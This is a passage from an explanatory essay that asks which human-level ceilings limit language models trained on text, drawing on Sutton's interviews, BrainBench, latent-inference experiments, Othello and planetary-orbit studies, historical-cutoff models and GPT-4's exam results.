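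A later result is more favorable to learning from text. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) ask whether a model that gives the exact probability of every text could be used to find out which sentences entail which others. Sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every situation where x is true. For example, "John has three cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the other way round.

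Suppose a language has only two sentences, "John has a cat" and "John has three cats", and John is equally likely to have one cat or three. Each writer knows how many he has and writes two sentences, picking each at random from the true ones. If John has one cat, the writer has to write "John has a cat" twice. If he has three, each of the four possible pairs has a probability of 1/4. Overall, "three cats" followed by "a cat" has a probability of 1/8, and so does "three cats" written twice. But "a cat" followed by "three cats" has a probability of 1/8, while "a cat" written twice has a probability of 5/8. Merrill and colleagues prove that for such writers x entails y exactly when the text xy is as probable as the text xx. It is therefore possible to work out from the probabilities alone that "John has three cats" entails "John has a cat", and that the reverse is false.

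Real people don't choose true sentences at random, so they also consider writers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice thought speakers generally do. For these writers, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares how often a writer who has written x continues with y and how often they stop. The right side does the same for a writer who has written y and then repeats it. If x entails y, then adding y to x tells the reader nothing new, just like repeating y, so the ratios are the same.

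The result assumes that writers avoid redundancy in a precise way, but people often repeat themselves for emphasis or because they have forgotten what they wrote. It also concerns relations between sentences, so it wouldn't help a model find the left side of a photograph. Merrill and colleagues calculate that estimating the probabilities by counting would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, for four-word sentences, and about ten million times as much text for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, which might make up for the missing text, but they suspected that the models of 2022 weren't accurate enough on rare sentences for this to work.

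## Which limit the best-known skeptics assert

Skeptics seldom say which of the four limits they mean. "A model can't go beyond its human data" could mean that it can't outdo the best author, that it can't add to what all authors know, or that it can't learn what the text gives no evidence for. Asking what result would make a skeptic give up the claim helps show which limit they mean.

The average-writer ceiling would be refuted if a model trained by imitation answered better than the typical author. A result like that of the chess model, which played far above everyone in its training games, would refute the best-writer ceiling. To refute the pooled-knowledge ceiling, a model would have to reach a correct conclusion that no author had stated. No result could refute the text-inference ceiling as a general principle, because it follows from Bayes' rule. But people who invoke it usually mean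 that text contains too little evidence for some particular ability, and they would be wrong if a model acquired that ability from text alone.

It also matters whether the result would still count if the model had been trained with reinforcement learning on checked results. If such a model proves a new theorem, that refutes the claim that language models can't discover anything, but a skeptic who thinks only that imitation can't discover anything may reply that this is the training they recommended.

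### Silver and Sutton on human data

David Silver led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that imitation is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently, but that it "in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics". The words "in isolation", "likely" and "many" qualify the claim, so refuting it would take superhuman results from imitation alone in many important fields, not just one chess model that beats its sources.

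One of their reasons is that the supply of useful text is running out. They think developers have used most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will, and that progress from human data alone is slowing. This argument doesn't put the limit at human level, since a model could run out of useful text while still well below that level or after passing it.

They also write that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people now understand and "cannot be captured by existing human data". The first claim doesn't imply the second. In 1985 nobody understood that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, but existing articles contained the evidence. But if nobody has measured anything relevant to the strength of a new alloy, no amount of reading will reveal it. Silver and Sutton don't separate the two cases, so they could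 mean either the pooled-knowledge ceiling or the text-inference ceiling.

They are clearer about reinforcement learning on human ratings, under which, they write, "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". This states the pooled-knowledge ceiling in almost the same words and extends it to a form of post-training. They argue that an expert who rates a proposal judges it before anyone has seen its consequences, so the model can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. Suppose that a familiar treatment helps 60% of patients and an unfamiliar one helps 80%, but doctors who compare the two on paper prefer the familiar one seven times in ten. Training on the doctors' ratings makes the model recommend the familiar treatment more often, while training on patients' outcomes favors the unfamiliar one.

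Silver and Sutton call this second signal a grounded reward, and it can still come from a person. For example, someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty is reporting a consequence of the recipe, while someone who judges the recipe by reading it is predicting how the cake will taste.

The argument supports a weaker limit than the one they state. People can often recognize a good answer they couldn't have produced, as Cunningham says of summaries and persuasive arguments. A mathematician may be able to check a proof she would never have found, and her ratings can then reward a theorem that is new to everyone, though not a discovery she would wrongly reject. The limit is therefore what raters can recognize, which may be well above what anybody already knows.

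Silver and Sutton also argue from history. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. They argue that each advance required people to test hypotheses against the world, and that a system that doesn't do this will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", however sophisticated it is.

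This is persuasive for the earliest case, since people had written down almost no experiments 5,000 years ago, but less so for later ones. By 1905 physicists had published the main experimental results that special relativity explains, and Einstein worked out the theory without doing any experiments himself. So although someone had to interact with the world, it didn't have to be the person who drew the conclusion.

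Neither of them concludes that language models are stuck. They write that the move to learning from experience may already have started, even for language models, and that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is a sufficient foundation. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. If a language model trained this way proves a new theorem, that supports their position. They would be wrong if a model trained only on human text and human ratings made discoveries in many fields.

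### Whether to start from a language model

Five months later Sutton took a harder line. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an episode of Patel's podcast, that language models are about "mimicking people" and not about figuring out what to do. Patel proposed starting with a model that has learned from human text and then letting it learn from experience, which *Welcome to the Era of Experience* seems to allow. Such a model would get some answers right from the beginning, and training could build on those. Sutton disagreed, saying that trying to get by without a goal is "exactly starting in the wrong place".

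His reason is that prior knowledge has to be a guess about something the learner can later check. A chess player's guess about a good move counts as knowledge because the game shows who wins. In a conversation, Sutton says, nothing tells a language model which reply was right, so it has no truth to check its guesses against. This argument has little to do with how skilled the people in the training data are. Patel answered that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton disagreed because predicting tokens doesn't influence them.

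He also said that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. The difference is smaller than he suggests because people often write down what happened, as doctors do in hospital notes. Sutton's better point is that a model learns nothing lasting from a wrong prediction. When a user says something that the model gave a low probability, the model's weights stay the same. Patel pointed out that a model can switch approaches halfway through a math problem when the first isn't working. That flexibility is useful, but it ends with the conversation.

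A mathematical discovery by a language model would probably not change Sutton's mind. When Patel mentioned that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that "the math problems are different". He said that a model doing mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof, and that the consequences of assumptions can be worked out by computation, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

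In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods that rely on human knowledge. But he doesn't claim that starting from human text must fail. He told Patel that there is never any reason why starting with human knowledge "has to be bad", but that in practice it always has been. He speculated that this is because researchers get locked into that approach.

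This is a forecast about which of two approaches will win. A language model could surpass every human at every subject and still lose to a system that learned entirely from experience, so the forecast doesn't imply any of the four ceilings. The forecast would be wrong if systems that started from human text stayed ahead. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, defends starting from human text. According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data is ‘a big mistake’*, he compares language models to ghosts distilled from human writing, as opposed to animals grown through experience, and considers it legitimate to keep refining them.

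Sutton came closest to stating a ceiling later in the interview, when Patel imagined human-level AI systems helping to build better ones. If they weren't superhuman already, Sutton said, "the knowledge that they might impart would be not superhuman". Taken literally, this means a student can't learn more from teachers than the teachers know. It could be the best-writer ceiling or the pooled-knowledge ceiling, depending on whether we consider the teachers individually or together. The chess experiments count against the best-writer reading. But Sutton was talking in passing about AI systems teaching other AI systems, so the remark is weak evidence of what he thinks about human text.

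### Too little information, and nobody to judge it

By 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed had founded Oak Lab to build systems that never stop learning. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode, Sutton says that language models let developers use enormous amounts of computation, but that the approach "eventually gets limited by that information". He argues that the internet is finite and that the world is massively bigger than everything people have stored on it.

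Here Sutton asserts the text-inference ceiling, because he attributes the limit to what the text contains, not to the ability of the people who wrote it. He is surely right that most of the world isn't on the internet. He tells his investor hosts that he cares what they are thinking and couldn't learn it from any dataset. But the limit could still be above or below human level on a given subject.

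Many developers hope to get past the limit with synthetic data, which is training data that a program generates. Sutton calls this "a big mistake". Javed argues that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. For example, an expert would have to work out what data would teach a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, unless the drone could learn from its own flights.

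One of the hosts, Sonya Huang, objected that the loss already shows whether a dataset helps, and that several self-driving car companies have trained mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers build those simulations and correct them whenever they differ from real roads. That is a good answer for cars and drones, but it is less convincing for mathematics, where a proof checker can sort good examples from bad ones without an expert. Silver and Sutton count AlphaProof's hundred million proofs as experience, although a program generated all of them. They object instead to a fixed procedure for generating data, because a learner that keeps improving will outgrow it.

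Most of the episode is about a different complaint, that a language model's weights never change after its release. Javed is happy with any amount of training before release, and says the big disagreement is that "we don't let them learn after that". He accepts two commercial products as examples of continual learning, Tab and Composer, from the programming tool Cursor. Tab is an autocomplete feature whose developers update its weights using data from its users. He considers the method inefficient because one person's preferences compete with everybody else's.

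A model can be superhuman without learning on the job, though such learning matters a great deal for an assistant that has to find out how a particular company works. AlphaZero's weights were fixed during its matches, and it still played chess better than any person. The complaint that models don't learn on the job would also apply to a model that had learned everything from experience before its weights were fixed.

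In a talk covered by The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton describes discovery as three steps: producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. He says ordinary generative AI does the first but not the second. He illustrates this with an old joke about research that is novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. A model may well produce a valuable new idea, but he says the idea "flickers away and is lost" if nothing recognizes its value.

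On this view, a model can exceed the pooled-knowledge ceiling. Suppose a model trained to imitate mathematicians writes a correct proof of an open conjecture once in 10,000 attempts. In 100,000 attempts, it will write about ten correct proofs. A proof checker can pick them out, but without one they are practically worthless because nobody will read through all the wrong ones. Strictly speaking, imitation alone has taken the model beyond what all writers together know, but Sutton would say that it has discovered nothing until something evaluates the proofs.

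Sutton considers several systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code. Claude Code is a programming tool built on Anthropic's language models, and it can run a program to see whether it works. So he isn't claiming that all language models are limited. The Decoder also interprets his criticism as applying to models that don't evaluate their own output as they run, but not to language models that work with search, tools or proof checkers.

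Another system on Sutton's list, AlphaFold, fits his argument less well. DeepMind trained it to predict protein shapes, mainly using shapes that biologists had already measured. This is closer to imitation than to trial and error, though AlphaFold imitated measurements rather than people's opinions. Much text also records measurements, which is why Yudkowsky expects more from predicting it.

It is unclear whether Sutton changed his mind between the interview and the talk. He rejected language models as a starting point in 2025, and in 2026 he praised a system that starts from one. But he may think both that language models can make discoveries when something checks their output and that systems without human data will eventually make better discoveries. On the podcast he said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but he had already told Patel that much the same was true in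 principle.

### Objections that would apply without imitation

Some of the best-known criticisms of language models don't depend on who wrote the training text. Sutton told Patel that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, finds a solution to the problems the network was trained on but does nothing to favor a solution that carries over to new problems. He added that training a network on something new often makes it worse at what it learned before. Both criticisms apply to deep learning in general, including networks that learn by playing against themselves.

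Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is best known for complaining that language models are unreliable. An unreliable model could still have superhuman ability. For example, it could prove a theorem that no person has managed to prove and then cite a paper that doesn't exist. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to test how well programs handle new problems, argued that models of GPT-4's generation relied heavily on memorized patterns. His claim is ambiguous because it resembles the pooled-knowledge ceiling, but a puzzle can be new to a model and still be easy for most people. A model that fails such a puzzle is below human level for some reason other than that ceiling.

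The computer scientist Yann LeCun often argues that text carries far less information about the physical world than a small child takes in by looking around. This is an argument for the text-inference ceiling. It is strongest for abilities such as clearing a table and much weaker for law or algebra, which people also learn largely by reading.

### Who holds what

The table includes the skeptics from earlier sections whose wording is specific enough to classify. The last column shows whether the claim also covers models trained beyond imitating text.

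| Speaker | Date | Deciding words | Limit | Covers further training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | 2020 | Form alone cannot teach meaning | Text-inference | Not if it adds images or other contact with the world |
| Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik | 2023 | Models imitate but do not innovate "(yet)" | Pooled-knowledge | Unclear |
| Horowitz | 2024 | "limit is going to be the smartest humans" | Best-writer | Unclear |
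| Wolf | 2025 | Models mostly fill in gaps between known things | Pooled-knowledge, later only the finding of new questions | Yes |
| Silver and Sutton | April 2025 | "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge" | Pooled-knowledge, in places text-inference | Yes for human ratings, no for grounded rewards |
| Sutton, to Patel | September 2025 | "exactly starting in the wrong place" | None of the four | Yes, as a forecast, with mathematics set apart |
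| Sutton, to Sequoia Capital | 2026 | "eventually gets limited by that information" | Text-inference | Yes for synthetic data, no for experience |
| Sutton, in The Decoder | 2026 | "it flickers away and is lost" | A weaker form of pooled-knowledge | No |

None of these people defends the average-writer ceiling. Sutton mentions "what average people like" in his interview with Patel, but only to say that an assistant has to learn the preferences of the particular people it works with.

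Summaries of the skeptics' views are often cruder than the views themselves. According to the page for Patel's interview, Sutton "thinks LLMs are a dead end". Just below, Patel reconstructs the argument as the claim that such models can't learn on the job and that a new architecture will make them obsolete. Sequoia Capital introduces its episode by saying Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. According to The Next Web, he said this about language itself, which would have no bearing on how well a model can use language.

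Some people retell *Welcome to the Era of Experience* without the words "in isolation" and "likely", and conclude that a system that imitates people can at best match them. This version is broader than what Silver and Sutton wrote, and much easier to refute. A chess model that beats everyone it learned from is enough to disprove it, but doesn't disprove their claim.

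## Experiments on whether models find what no text states

An experiment can separate the pooled-knowledge ceiling from the text-inference ceiling only if it asks a question whose answer follows from the training text but which nobody has written down. The questions that combined two specialists' subjects met this condition, but they were about an invented world, and each required only two facts. Other researchers have used real science and many more clues.

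### Predicting the results of neuroscience studies

The best-known comparison with human experts dates from early 2024, so its models are now several generations old. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built BrainBench, a test of picking the real abstract over an altered version. The real abstracts were published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists on the team rewrote 200 of them, keeping the background and methods but changing the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or replacing "decreases" with "increases".

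People read both versions and chose one. For the models, Luo and colleagues calculated each version's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. For example, if a model's average loss is 2.30 on the first version and 2.31 on the second, the perplexities are 9.97 and 10.07, so the first version counts as the model's choice.

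The models averaged 81.4% correct and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4%. When Luo and colleagues counted only the people whose self-rated expertise on an item was in the top 20%, the human average rose to 66.2%. Because guessing gives 50%, the gap in knowledge is larger than the gap in scores. If test-takers guess whenever they don't know the result, 81.4% correct means knowing about 63% of the results, and 63.4% means knowing about 27%. Base models did better than versions trained further for conversation, so the ability seems to come from next-token prediction.

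These results would mean little if the abstracts had been in the models' training data, so Luo and colleagues compared how well a general-purpose compression program could shrink each passage with how well a model predicted it. If the program can't shrink a passage much but the model predicts it easily, the model has probably memorized it. By this test, the models had memorized the Gettysburg Address but not the BrainBench abstracts. However, where the training data was known, articles in it scored much like articles outside it, so the test could easily miss an abstract that appeared in the training data once.

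Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although preprints of the early ones were more likely to be in their training data. Luo and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience articles, leaving out preprints and the BrainBench abstracts, and it too beat the experts.

So the models probably predicted results that were not in their training data. But this doesn't show that they exceed what neuroscientists collectively know. If eleven experts were each right 63.4% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 82% of the time, slightly more often than the models. Some of the studies may also have confirmed what earlier papers reported, in which case memorizing those papers would have been enough. And picking the real result out of two is much easier than proposing it,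 which Luo and colleagues leave to future systems.

The models seem to use different evidence from people. Items that were hard for one model were usually hard for the others (a correlation of 0.75), but were only slightly more likely to be hard for people (0.15). The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, without the background and methods. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), reported that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did well on BrainBench. A model that reads backward gets the conclusion before the methods, so it probably hasn't learned to reason from a study's design to its outcome. It seems more likely that both kinds of model have learned which methods and results tend to occur together.

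### Facts scattered across training documents

No one can tell which articles led a model to a BrainBench answer. In another 2024 experiment, described in *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the clues themselves. They wanted to know whether, if developers deleted every statement of a dangerous fact from the training text, a model would still reconstruct it from what remained.

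The researchers gave five well-known cities meaningless names, such as City 50337 for Paris. They then trained GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements per city giving its distance from known cities, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometers from Sydney. One distance narrows the location to a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third shows which point is right. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers from the renamed city, so the model couldn't simply guess a close neighbor. The distances also contained small random errors.

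Treutlein and colleagues then asked the model what City 50337 was, without including any of the statements in the prompt or letting it reason in writing. Across ten training runs, it named the right city 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for picking one of the five at random. It also did fairly well on questions that required a further step. When asked about food in the unknown city, with dishes from neighboring countries as the alternatives, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

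Another task required far more clues. The models saw individual tosses of biased coins and had to learn each coin's bias. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models weren't good at stating the bias. But those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin, and this difference was enough to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly. The models must have combined information from more than a hundred documents.

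The models struggled when the hidden facts were more complicated. After seeing only inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could usually write down a simple function such as x + 14, and even x + 883, but it struggled with functions that both multiplied and added. When it had to apply one learned function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%. In the hardest version, each document used one of two functions without indicating which, and the models usually couldn't identify the two functions, though they did better than chance.

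GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3 on one of these, a logic task. They didn't compare the models with people, but anyone with a globe and a pair of compasses could find Paris from three of the distances, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can exceed human level. But it counts against the strict pooled-knowledge ceiling, because none of the documents stated that City 50337 was Paris.

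The inference was much easier than it would be from ordinary text. The models received thousands of similar statements about one hidden fact, and they already knew Paris well, so they only had to work out which familiar city fit. Swanson drew his hypothesis about fish oil from 59 articles written for other purposes, and he had no familiar answer to recognize. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage anything that complex in practice.

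### Board positions that no transcript shows

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs, and each move can flip some of the opponent's discs. A transcript lists only the squares where the players put their discs, so a reader has to work out what the board looks like. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in such transcripts. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, even though it had never received a board or the rules. The network had learned something that its text implied but never stated, although it didn't know more than people, since the players could see the board.

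It is less clear how much of the board such a network has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took a network that already predicted Othello moves well and trained it further to output the whole board. The boards it produced often had mistakes, but the legal moves on an incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one exactly. Two different positions can allow the same moves, and a network learning to predict the next move gains little from distinguishing them.

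They also tested whether networks used the board when learning something new. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move sequences that lead to the same position. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) scored 0.703 with earlier training on Othello games and 0.708 without it. The Othello training also made the transformer worse at telling different positions apart, lowering its score from 0.843 to 0.624. Four other kinds of network did improve on the first measure after Othello training. A network can therefore contain information about the board but make little use of it when learning something new.

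### Predicting planets without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment is about planets. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

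The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems it hadn't seen, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict forces, using 1% of the true forces as examples, and it did poorly on our own solar system. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five didn't contain the distance.

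These formulas summarize bad predictions, so we shouldn't take them for laws that the network has learned. Part of the failure may also come from the data. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that doubling its mass barely changes its orbit, although it doubles the force. Heavy and light planets would therefore produce nearly the same training data, and no learner could tell them apart. Vafa and colleagues' comparison model did recover Newton's law, but they had given it the masses. Even so, a network that had learned the law should have predicted forces that fall with the square of the distance, whatever masses it used.

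In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. To an untrained network these tokens are unrelated symbols, so it has to learn that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned this only roughly, which would make it hard to calculate a distance. They gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added random errors to the positions during training, so that the networks learned to cope with their own small mistakes. The predictions improved, but the networks didn't learn Newton's law until Liu and colleagues limited how many earlier positions the networks could use.

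For a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a Δt²

where r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a is its acceleration due to the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it toward the sun. A network that receives only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration to predict the next one. In such a network, Liu and colleagues could read off the force almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999 (where 1 would be a perfect fit). A network that received 100 positions instead represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, at 0.998, and the force only at about 0.9. It had found Kepler's method, which is to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it.

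The network that used Kepler's method also made better predictions. If two positions 0.2 time units apart are each off by 0.01 in opposite directions, the velocity calculated from them is off by 0.1, about a tenth of a planet's typical speed in these simulations. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of these errors.

The two methods agree for one planet and one sun, because Newton's law implies the ellipse. Their predictions differ when a comet passes close to Jupiter or a spacecraft fires its engine. Someone who knows only ellipses then has to wait for new observations and fit a new curve, while Newton's law can predict the new path at once. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model must learn mechanisms like Newton's law to predict situations radically unlike its training data.

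A network can thus predict very well with an incomplete or false account of the world, as long as that account gives the right answers for the training data. When two accounts fit the training data equally well, the network's tendencies determine which one it learns, and in these experiments those tendencies depended on how many positions it could see. The text-inference ceiling may therefore be far above what a particular model learns from the same text, and we can't use accurate predictions in familiar cases to measure the gap. This also applies to BrainBench, since a model could learn which results usually follow from which methods without learning why.

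However, ordinary text is more varied than a set of simulated orbits. It describes comets, spacecraft and tides as well as planets, and a single mechanism that explains all of them would reduce a model's loss on many passages. A language model is therefore more likely to learn the mechanism than a model trained on simulated orbits, although it may instead learn a separate rule for each case.

### Models that have read only old text

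A real discovery would be a more demanding test. Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a certain date, which in principle makes a test like Wolf's possible. The most ambitious proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggested in February 2026 that a system trained only on knowledge up to 1911 should try to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence.

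Nobody had stated the theory by 1911, so success would clearly refute the pooled-knowledge ceiling. It is harder to say how much of the theory the existing text implied. Astronomers had published an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. But there was little other evidence, and several theories of gravity might have been reasonable candidates.

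The existing models are fairly small. The largest in the table is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). The sizes of Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models of the same kind.

| Model | Text ends | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |
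| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion |
| GPT-1914 | 1914 | 0.77 billion | 26.5 billion |

Levine and colleagues mention Hassabis's question and suggest testing models on later inventions such as the helicopter and the photocopier, but they don't report any such test. They measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to talkie. The surprise increases after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the paper on TypewriterLM, reports that talkie's loss is 41% higher on text from after its cutoff than on text from before it. The figure is 30% for TypewriterLM and 42% for a version of Llama 3.1 with a cutoff of 2023. Later text contains new names and words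 as well as new events, so these figures don't show how well a model can anticipate events.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained only on text from 1930 or earlier could learn to program in Python from a few examples in the prompt. They gave the models 100 attempts at each problem. All the correct solutions were either one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. With 100 attempts, the model could also have made this change by chance, but performance on the Python problems did improve slowly with model size.

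If one of these models appeared to derive relativity, people would first suspect that its training text already described the theory. Later text easily gets into an old collection, because some documents have the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text for anachronisms, but information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency still got into an earlier version, and some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany got into the current one. Even one token in a million from after 1930 would amount to 260,000 tokens, about the length of a long book, and a single physics textbook would be enough to invalidate the test.

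Post-training can also bring in later knowledge. Levine and colleagues used Claude to rate talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this makes its behavior less true to the period. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has a similar problem with physics. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model includes some data from after 1900, although Hla has also trained a version without it. Another card, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, lists further training on physics texts from before 1905. Max Planck introduced the quantum in December 1900 to explain the radiation of hot bodies, so those texts may contain the answer to one of the puzzles Hla later tested the model on.

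A further version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was trained by reinforcement learning on observations that contradict 19th-century physics, including radiation from hot bodies, the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. If the grader had access to the modern explanations, the rewards would have steered the model toward them. Any success of this version is therefore weak evidence about what old text implies.

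We would learn even less from a failure, because these models are weak for other reasons. They have little text to learn from, and most of it is scanned text with many errors. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, a model trained on conventionally scanned text achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts, which adds to the leakage problem.

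To measure how much the old text limited talkie, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of computation. The modern model did better on standard tests. Removing questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 closed about half the gap, and the researchers suspect that scanning errors and the choice of subjects explain the rest. The two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

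GPT-1914, the smallest model in the table, can lose track of what it is saying within a sentence. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) includes a passage in which it explains that a photographic exposure "must not exceed one second at least". If a model this weak can't derive relativity, we learn nothing about what the books of 1914 imply.

Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which should be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. ChatGPT was originally based on GPT-3.5, which did poorly at working out which blocks made Yiu and colleagues' machine light up. A model at that level would probably fail Hassabis's test even if the answer could be worked out from the physics of 1911.

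A more recent cutoff would leave far more text to train on, most of it already digital. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions TiMaGPT, a series of twelve English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, built so that researchers can test forecasts on models that have not read the outcome. These models are only as large as the smallest GPT-2. A much larger model with a cutoff of 2015 could be tested on the discoveries of the following decade, if its developers could make sure that nobody had edited the web pages in its training data after 2015.

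## What the record of GPT-4 and its contemporaries shows about each limit

From 2023 to early 2025, people who argued about a human-level ceiling mostly had GPT-4 and its competitors in mind. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what AI systems can do today. The models are still good evidence about imitation because their ability came mainly from next-token prediction. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning on checked results.

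OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's exam scores before and after post-training. On the multiple-choice questions of 28 exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model averaged 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed in both directions, with calculus falling from 66.7% to 57.8% and chemistry rising from 58.3% to 71.7%. Imitation alone therefore produced roughly the same multiple-choice results overall. OpenAI could not fairly compare essays, because post-training also teaches a model to follow the instructions for writing one.

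### Exams and the people who take them

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams without training it specifically for them. By OpenAI's estimates, it reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, and the 88th on the LSAT, the equivalent for law school. It scored in the top 1% in the semifinal of the USA Biology Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. It was much worse at writing about literature, scoring 2 out of 5 on the AP English Literature exam, between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

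Memorized questions probably don't explain GPT-4's good exam results. OpenAI searched the training text for excerpts from the exams and found matches for 39% of the LSAT questions. When it removed those questions, GPT-4's score rose from 163 to 169. The search would have missed reworded copies, though.

The most famous result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for that percentile in OpenAI's report. The figure roughly fits a chart for the February exam in Illinois, but most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. Martínez estimated where the same score would fall in other groups.

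| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who takes the July exam | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(His abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile, not the 45th, on the whole exam compared with those who passed.) He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but doubted the grading of the essays. According to VnExpress's *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected his conclusion.

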